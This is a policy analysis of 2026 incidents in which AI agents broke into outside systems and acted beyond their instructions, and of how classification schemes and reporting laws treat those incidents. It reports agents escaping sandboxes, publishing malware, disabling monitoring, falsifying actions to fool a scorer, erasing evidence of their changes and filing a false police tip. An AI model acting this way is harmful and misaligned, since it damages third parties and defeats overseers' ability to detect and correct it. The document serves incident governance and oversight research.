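Manifold sells AI security, and customers who worry about undisclosed agent failures are more likely to buy it. Mitiga, the company behind TechRadar's tally, has a similar interest. Both counts still deserve consideration because they started from public material that others can examine. It would help if someone with no product to sell repeated the scoring, especially where it depends on a judgement about what counts as "fully" disclosed.

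### A company that looks harder finds more

A developer's published total depends on how many incidents happened, what share of them it found, and what share of those it published. Suppose two developers publish every incident they find. The first finds 10 of its 100 incidents, and the second finds all 20 of its incidents. The second developer reports twice as many incidents as the first, though it had a fifth as many.

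Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four because the company went back to its transcripts, and OpenAI keeps issuing notices from its long review. Meta has confirmed one case and has not published a review of its other runs. Ranking the developers by number of incidents would put Meta near the top for safety, but the ranking would mostly reflect how much each company had investigated and disclosed.

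Agents can also lower the count by interfering with monitoring. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites a finding, announced by OpenAI in early October, that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A developer with that problem might record fewer incidents even as its agents behaved worse.

The lawsuit could discourage companies from searching for incidents, because what they disclose could be used against them. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state drew on OpenAI's own disclosures for its case, and the figure of 80 also came from OpenAI. But California's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little, and a company that never searched could be accused of poor monitoring instead. How other companies respond may depend on whether the court counts OpenAI's disclosures in its favour.

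In the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will see records of flagged behaviour and of interventions. Those records come closest to what an outsider would need to count incidents, but Apollo's task is to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. None of the four is assigned to count past incidents again, so if anyone outside OpenAI examines the 80 cases one by one, it will probably be through the court in San Francisco.

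## How are such incidents classified, and where do the schemes disagree?

California counts losses of control, AISI counts unsanctioned actions and Anthropic counts incidents. These terms come from schemes that sort events differently, by who directed the agent, what went wrong, how much harm followed or how worrying the behaviour was. An event can therefore be serious under one scheme and not count under another, even when both are applied correctly.

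### The US agencies' definitions

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), that defines control incidents and near misses. A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator imposed. The limits may be "explicit or implicit", but must define the task's scope or keep humans in oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

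An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can cause a control incident even if it goes no further and does no damage to an outsider.

The agencies contrast this with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that jeopardise a system or its information without lawful authority, and violations of law or security policy. That definition concerns the system being targeted, whereas a control incident is one that an AI system causes. The Hugging Face breach was both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident even if no hacking is involved, while someone who breaks in with a stolen password, without using an agent, causes only a cybersecurity incident.

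The definitions leave "significant" to the reader's judgement. The agencies also advise each organisation to set its own severity scores, and they list shared scores as future work.

### Was an agent that was told to attack "uninstructed"?

Anthropic had told Mythos 5 to break into a target and said the model was offline. In July, Anthropic wrote that attacking an external system was "in line with the task" its models had been given. If an instruction to attack authorizes any attack the model chooses, then neither the malicious package nor the other break-ins during capture-the-flag tasks were control incidents.

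That reading seems too generous to the operator. The exercise concerned a fictional company, and although no prompt listed the systems in scope, a statement that there was no internet access implied that the targets were inside the test network. Nobody directed the model to publish malware in a public registry. NIST, NSA and CISA also list exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" among their examples, so the event still counts even though staff left a connection open. The definition also sets no condition on what the model believed. Anthropic revised its explanation of Mythos 5's behavior, but the package was a control incident under either explanation.

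The argument for the label "instructed" is stronger for the AISI runs in which a faulty prompt led agents to act outside their scope, although AISI had not asked for fake accounts or malicious code.

### Did the police tip break a limit?

It is hard to say which limit the agent broke when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions barred logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and anything "destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's description, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page had described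 no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic's instructions did not explicitly rule out the police tip, unless a false witness statement counts as "destructive", which is arguable. Otherwise, whether this was a control incident depends on what counts as an "implicit" limit. It would be too broad to include everything an operator would have ruled out if they had thought of it. That surely covers police tip lines, but operators can say the same about almost any outcome they regret, so every bad result would become a control incident. A narrower test is whether the action defeated a purpose that the instructions already made plain. Anthropic's list was fairly clearly meant to stop the model from doing damage on real websites, so the police tip counts as a control incident under this test.

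Search Engine Journal describes another case, in which Anthropic asked the same model to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted the form several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. That broke an explicit limit. The police tip was probably worse, though it may have broken only an implicit one. Whether a limit was explicit is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of an incident's severity.

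### Why hijacked agents are left out

The US agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection (an attacker's planted text) or from a backdoor deliberately built into the model. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar calls this a blind spot and objects more generally that the agencies' document takes the developers' point of view. None of the affected organisations on the writer's list was training or testing the agent that affected it. An organisation whose data is stolen suffers the same loss whether or not someone hijacked the agent.

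National Law Review explains the exclusion by saying that the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The distinction matters because a hijacked agent needs better protection against hostile text, while an agent that breaks in unprompted needs different training or tighter containment. A catalogue that mixed the two without marking them would not show which problem was growing.

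Despite the exclusion, a break-in by a hijacked agent is still a cybersecurity incident, and the TechRadar writer advises affected organisations to report it as one. The criticism is stronger in the first days after an event, when nobody may yet know whether the agent was hijacked. A catalogue that accepted only confirmed control incidents could not include the event until after an investigation.

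Agents that direct each other are also hard to classify. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent waited for another to post "GO". If the agent that posted it counts as an "adversarial source", then the one that obeyed counts as instructed. Classifying the group's actions as a whole makes more sense, because nobody outside the group directed them.

### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, grades how far a problem has progressed. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) lists seven "indicators", or behaviours that could signal movement towards a loss of control. They are scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. IST calls a documented example of one an "indication". Its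 Loss of Control Risk Schema has six levels, most of which can be met in more than one way.

| Level | Main criteria |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indications |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings that converge on one indicator, or isolated production incidents |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across production incidents, or two or more indicators in the same system or context |
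| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Fundamentally compromised controls, with harm at scale |

In August, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's first three incidents and AISI's incident at Level 2. IST reasoned that the agents' behaviour had moved beyond the test environment into production systems, meaning live systems in real use, and that all the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

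IST's criteria could support a higher rating. It found two indicators in the Hugging Face breach, which meets a condition for Level 3. In AISI's case it also found a third, deception and manipulation, and three indicators in a single case is listed under Level 4. That agent had also rewritten the record of its changes to remove evidence. A lower rating is defensible too, because Level 1 covers controlled evaluations and all of these agents were being evaluated. IST answers that the behaviour "manifested in deployment", but only the victim's system was deployed, not the agent.

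These problems arise partly because IST modelled its levels on schemes such as the UK's terrorism threat levels, which describe a general situation rather than a single attack. Level 2 seems a reasonable summary of what was public in early August, but it works less well as a label for one event.

Sources also use the term "loss of control" differently. IST's *Q&A* (2026) reserves it for models that diverge so far from their constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a plan for responding to such events, adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The incidents of 2026 were at most temporary losses of control in these senses, since each ended when someone cut the agent off, the run finished or the agent stopped. California must have used a much looser definition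 to reach its figure of 80. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) had warned that policymakers lacked a shared understanding of the term.

### Sorting by harm and by cause

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, separates events that have caused harm from events that might. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of an AI incident. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

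- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If there is a credible risk of harm but none has happened yet, the OECD's monitor of AI news calls the event a hazard.

The OECD monitor's entry on the summer's cases, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, describes hacks of outside companies that led to cybersecurity breaches, and lists economic and reputational harm. Yet it labels the event a hazard, on the grounds that no harm had been realised. AI software wrote both the summary and the explanation for the label, and it seems to have classified an article about future dangers instead of the break-ins.

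Even a careful human would find some of these cases hard to classify, because the OECD's definition does not mention unauthorised access. A company that has to replace every password an agent saw has lost staff time, which may or may not count as "harm to property". Cases involving personal data are easier, since reading the data could breach a privacy law that protects a fundamental right. The AI Incident Database avoids the problem by accepting events of "harm or near harm".

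Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between taxonomies of causes and taxonomies of harms. The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository classifies events by which entity caused them (a person or an AI system, for example), whether they were intentional, and when they happened relative to deployment. The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur.

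Sidhu and colleagues argue that a catalogue can use several taxonomies at once because they describe different aspects of an event. Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem because legal obligations depend on them. This seems right, but the existing taxonomies fit the 2026 incidents awkwardly. For instance, Mythos 5 published its package deliberately, but Anthropic spent weeks investigating whether it "intended" to attack a real company.

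Much of the work on AI incidents also assumes a product in use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives 12 types of failure from 695 public incidents. One of them, "boundary violation", covers agents that reach or act beyond what their users understood they had delegated, and this type fits many of the 2026 cases well. But the study included only deployed agents, so it would probably have excluded most incidents that happened in tests.

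### The companies' own labels

The labels companies use often imply who was at fault. In August Anthropic distinguished "sandbox escapes", in which a model exploits a flaw to get out, from "sandbox misconfigurations". It found no escapes in evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. The distinction helps whoever repairs the sandbox, but it makes no difference to the owner of an outside system, and an agent can cause a control incident by either route.

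Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) applies the label "unintended model actions" to the events it disclosed in October, including the police tip. They range from using link shorteners to get around a tool's limits to exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. In the server case, according to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's code and used it to finish its calculations. Many security specialists would call that an intrusion, which is a stronger term than Anthropic's.

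OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the kinds of failure its tests cover, including circumventing restrictions, misleading users, taking improper actions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. The Hugging Face breach fits at least three of these, so they can't serve as mutually exclusive categories for incidents.

The Indian cyber agency CERT-In used more neutral words, describing what the models did without a theory of why. It wrote that their actions "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks", according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* reports that CERT-In's advisory also deals separately with criminals who used AI tools against Indian companies. The US agencies make much the same distinction.

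### Four events under each scheme

In the Indian cases, agents used exposed credentials and loose cloud permissions to read business records, including personal data. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that agents found and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but CERT-In has not publicly named the developers.

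IST assigned the Level 2 ratings for the first two events in the table below, and the last row gives labels that the companies or CERT-In used. The other entries come from applying each scheme's wording to the public facts.

| Scheme | Hugging Face breach | Malicious package | Police tip | Indian cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US control incident | Yes; broke explicit instructions | Yes; broke an implicit limit | Probably; implicit limit | Yes, on CERT-In's account |
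| US cybersecurity incident | Yes | Yes | Doubtful; police found no unauthorised access | Yes |
| IST indicators | Resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | Resource acquisition | Possibly deception | Resource acquisition |
| IST level | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| OECD | Incident, if recovery costs or copied data count as harm | Incident, on the same condition | Hazard | Incident, if reading the data breached privacy rights |
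| MIT causal | AI; intentional; internal test | AI; intent disputed; before release | AI; probably unintentional; released model in internal use | AI; intent unknown; research and evaluation |
| CSET harm | Probably tangible, occurred | Probably tangible, occurred | No tangible harm known | Probably intangible, occurred |
| Label used | Security incident, later misalignment | Operational failure, later misalignment | Unintended model action | Exceeded authorisation |

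Almost every scheme classifies the Hugging Face breach as serious. The classification of the police tip varies most between schemes. It is probably a control incident, but it may not be a cybersecurity incident, and under the OECD's scheme it is only a hazard. The Indian cases are hard to classify mainly because CERT-In has not disclosed how many organisations or records were involved, and no one has published the agents' instructions.

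### What should make an incident severe?

People can often check how much harm an incident did, and affected organisations care most about harm. Anthropic used this measure in July, when it said the Opus 4.7 case had the most serious impact of its three incidents, and in October, when it said the police tip and similar events had "minimal real-world impact". The police department's system had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

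How much harm an incident causes can depend on luck. Anthropic had no part in the filtering that caught the tip. The malicious package might have reached ordinary users if PyPI had not removed it so quickly. Philadelphia's police argued that their safeguards limited the impact but did not make what the model did any less serious. A scale based on harm alone would also put AISI's incident near the bottom because a maintainer refused the malicious code, yet IST considers that incident the most concerning case it examined.

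Counting the harm that could have happened corrects for luck, but assessors need a limit, or they could count remote possibilities such as a false tip leading to a wrongful conviction or a malicious package causing a national blackout. The US agencies' phrase for near misses, "reasonably foreseeable or imminent", offers a workable limit. It would include detectives wasting time on the tip, which would have happened if the spam filter had been weaker, but not a conviction, which would also have required many people to make mistakes. Assessors would still disagree about the cases in between.

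A developer deciding whether to retrain a model has good reason to judge incidents by the model's behaviour rather than by the damage done. When Anthropic did this in September, Mythos 5 replaced Opus 4.7 as its main concern. Anthropic rated three aspects of each model's behaviour on a scale from red to green. Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange, while Opus 4.7 received a green and two yellows, even though it had deleted a user's account. Anthropic reasoned similarly about its October cases. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, the company did not want to play them down, because the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more powerful.

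Ratings of behaviour are the least stable, however. Anthropic first praised its research model for stopping, then found in replays that it usually carried on. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and a false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A rating based on a hacking exercise may therefore exaggerate the danger to ordinary customers, though this does not lessen the harm to a company the agent attacked during the exercise.

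How serious the Indian cases look depends on whether they are judged by how the agents gained access or by what data they read. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* points out that the agents in India seem only to have used access that others had left exposed, whereas at Hugging Face they went on to exploit software flaws. But the Indian cases look worse than the Australian ones when judged by data, because agents read personal information in India, while OpenAI found no evidence that they had read individuals' medical records in Australia. CERT-In rated its advisory "critical", while the official who spoke to The Indian Express called the damage relatively limited. These assessments can both be right because the advisory also warned about criminal attacks.

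One score can't serve the affected organisation and the developer equally well, so it would be better to rate harm and behaviour separately. The first rating, made before anyone has studied either, should probably be based on the access the agent obtained. Administrator rights over a company's servers allow far more damage than a login to one database, and logs can often show within days which the agent had. Rating by access would underrate agents that work by deceiving people, such as the one in AISI's test. For those, the first rating should be based on what the targeted person could have done if the deception had succeeded.

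### Which distinctions are facts?

An operator can record many of these distinctions as soon as it finds an incident. They include what the exact instructions were, whether the network was open, which model ran and whether it had been released, whose systems it reached and which credentials it used. What the agent read, changed or deleted is also factual, but can take longer to establish. For example, Anthropic did not report until September that Opus 4.7 had deleted an account.

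Anyone classifying an incident has to judge whether a limit was implicit, whether an action was significant, whether the agent meant to do harm, and whether the cause was misalignment or a badly built test. Any severity rating that depends on those answers is also a judgement. Anthropic changed its judgement of the cause of its first three incidents within six weeks. It currently thinks the model behind the police tip was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but Search Engine Journal reports that this view may change with further analysis.

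Written criteria can make such judgements more consistent. Two researchers on Wang and colleagues' study separately decided whether each of 50 candidate incidents belonged in their collection and, if not, why. They agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Another taxonomy that Sidhu and colleagues describe, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, marks each label "known" or "potential" to show how firmly the evidence supports it. If Anthropic had marked "operational failure" as only a potential cause in July, readers would have had some warning that the explanation might change.

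## What must companies report by law?

When OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, no US law clearly required the announcement. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make AI developers report some incidents, but these laws cover much less than the federal agencies' term "control incident" does. The European Union's rules cover somewhat more than the state laws. Data-breach laws also apply, but they mostly bind the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, and that organisation may not know about the intrusion.

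### California's definition

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires "frontier developers" to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions:

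- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

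A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

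Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

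Little of this reaches the public. The reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information. The office may also pass individual reports to the federal government or to state agencies. The section does not require anyone to tell the affected organisation.

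### Why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, so only the description about deception could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had compared the breach with each part of that description in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every match uncertain.

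They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet published evidence that the agents hid what they were doing. METR's August report makes deception easier to argue, because it found that agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer and that at least 96 transcripts contained falsified actions. But a test scorer may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

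The law's exception for evaluations probably doesn't matter here. It applies only to incidents involving deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against an assigned target. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, saying the law covers incidents outside an evaluation.

The last part, an increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both kinds of conduct appear in the law. But the breach would also have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and it caused no injuries and fairly limited financial harm. California's reading is therefore defensible, though a lawyer could dispute it.

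The bigger problem is that a developer has to judge how relevant an incident is to catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to find this out. OpenAI took five weeks to publish its technical account of the breach, and its explanation of why the agents did it was still unclear.

In September 2025 California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident by limiting some categories to events that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, the state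 senator who wrote it, believes the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 also leaves out evaluators. Testing other companies' models does not make AISI or Irregular a frontier developer, so neither would have had to report to California even if someone had been hurt. The model's developer would have had to report the incident once it found out.

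### What California may change

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the order cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

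The agencies' report came out on 16 November. It recommends wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says the recommendations are not binding and need legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

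In August, OpenAI had already asked for SB 53 to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it wouldn't cover the edits to the German wiki or the false police tip, since neither involved anyone's confidential information. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, would also require companies to monitor for this conduct but not explicitly to report it.

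Widening the law's definition to cover more incidents would matter more than shortening its deadline. OpenAI discovered the Australian Medicare intrusion on 11 August. Had the law covered it, a report would have been due by 26 August under the present deadline and by 13 August under the proposed one. Both dates are well before 10 September, when OpenAI told Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California, and neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the intrusion.

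### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena found that New York, California and Illinois (in SB 315) define that term identically, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts in all three states.

New York nearly had a broader test. Under the version of its bill that both houses of the Legislature passed in June 2025, developers would have had to report any incident that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*). The bill also mentioned models that act without a user's request. To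 be reportable, a breach would still have had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody would have needed to prove that a model had deceived its developer.

Matias and Zhang (2026), two researchers at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, think even a broad definition would miss much of the danger. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* summarises an October memo to New York on what the Act leaves out. They object to using the cost and computing power of training to decide who is covered, because an agent's risk also depends on how independently it acts, what tools it has and where someone uses it. A cheap model with access to a company's payments could do more damage than an expensive one that only answers questions.

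Matias and Zhang also point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what goes wrong. They want reporting to extend to the businesses that deploy the models. In the case of the volunteer report about Grok, MiniMax and GLM models probing a US government site, for example, whoever ran the benchmarks may have had the only transcripts. Matias and Zhang also criticise the lack of agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and argue that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose cheaper reporting tools and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

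### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

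- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the law, sets specific deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days for a disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

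OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but that doesn't show that the law required it to. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. METR attributed about 95% of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's clearest duty to report would come from the rest of the activity, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. The attack fits the Code's five-day category better than it fits any of the four harms in the Act.

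The EU doesn't require the AI Office to publish these reports. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, which could give US agencies facts that US law doesn't entitle them to.

Article 73 separately requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but shorter for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent in a hacking evaluation, or one looking up medicine spending, is not a high-risk system, so the article probably doesn't apply to any of the 2026 cases.

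### Washington's demand

Within days of being set up by President Trump on 4 October, and after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but specified neither sanctions nor a way to monitor compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

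Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that there were none yet. The task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one, because that takes a statute or a regulation made under a statute. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days from its creation to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027.

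Clayton said the task force had told Anthropic to help the entities its agents had affected and to patch their systems. SB 53's reporting section does not require this kind of help, but companies may still comply with such demands, because few would want to defy the White House openly. Clayton also linked the demand to an accord that leading developers signed after meeting Trump in late September. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

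Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, was assigned to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the day after news of his assignment. The task force's demand is broader than the agencies' definition of a control incident because it covers jailbreaks and hacks of AI companies as well as agents that misbehave without instruction.

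California's SB 53 could make voluntary federal reporting guidance enforceable. The state's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's own reporting rules if it judges the federal requirements equivalent or stricter. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal document breaks California law if it fails to comply with it.

Members of Congress have proposed bills on AI incidents, but none has become law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined incident reporting with transparency rules, independent audits and emergency powers, and would have overridden state law in three areas, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. By 4 December, the act was one of three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Another bill, Senator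 Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is meant to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

### Data-breach and securities law

All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains. Healthcare and finance companies also have federal duties. In the EU, an organisation must tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

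Breach notification laws generally apply to whoever holds the data. If an agent breaks into a company and reads its customers' records, the company has to notify the customers. The agent's developer usually has no duty under these laws to notify anyone, even though it may be the only party that knows about the intrusion. For the companies that learned of an intrusion only from Anthropic, the legal deadline for giving notice may have started running when Anthropic told them, months after the intrusion.

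Developers have the duty to give notice when they hold the data themselves. The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted had come from its own users, but OpenAI had removed identifying details. Many state laws protect only listed items, such as Social Security numbers or account details, so those laws may not have required OpenAI to give notice.

Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule, too, mainly covers attacks on a company's own systems, so it probably would not require Google to disclose a Gemini model's entry into three other companies. Google is also so large that the incident was unlikely to affect its share price. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when their agents' intrusions happened.

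The table applies these laws to three of the cases.

| Regime | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | Not reportable, according to state officials | Almost certainly not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Not yet in force; same definition as California | Same | Same |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | OpenAI notified; whether it had to is arguable | Doubtful, since no listed harm is known | No listed harm |
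| White House demand | Came after the event | Came after the event | Came after Anthropic had told the police |
| Data-breach law | Hugging Face's duty, if the agents reached protected personal data | Services Australia's duty, but no known access to patient records | No known data breach |

The police tip may also fall outside SB 53 because the model involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the duty covers only models above the computing threshold. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered.

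### GovAI's seven recommendations

In an 18 September policy brief for GovAI, an AI governance think tank, Zaheed Kara argues that existing regimes failed at both of their purposes, finding incidents and learning from them. Several jurisdictions already required reporting, but the public heard about the 2026 cases from developers, affected companies, government evaluators and independent researchers. The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to routinely share what they learn.

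Kara recommends widening reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's SB 53 already covers some unreleased models in principle, since its report form has a question about internal use. Adding near misses would therefore be the larger change there.

OpenAI staff recognised the misuse of the package service Artifactory on 27 June. If the law had required the company to report this as a near miss within 15 days, the deadline would have been 12 July, a day after the attack on Hugging Face began. A 48-hour deadline would have been 29 June. Even if a state office had done nothing useful with the report, writing it might have helped OpenAI's leaders understand the problem before the attack.

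Three more recommendations are to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, make developers preserve specified data, and create more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose agent had attacked it. Even with a legal mandate, it is difficult for investigators to be independent if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. California's November recommendations include considering whether officials should assign the auditors instead.

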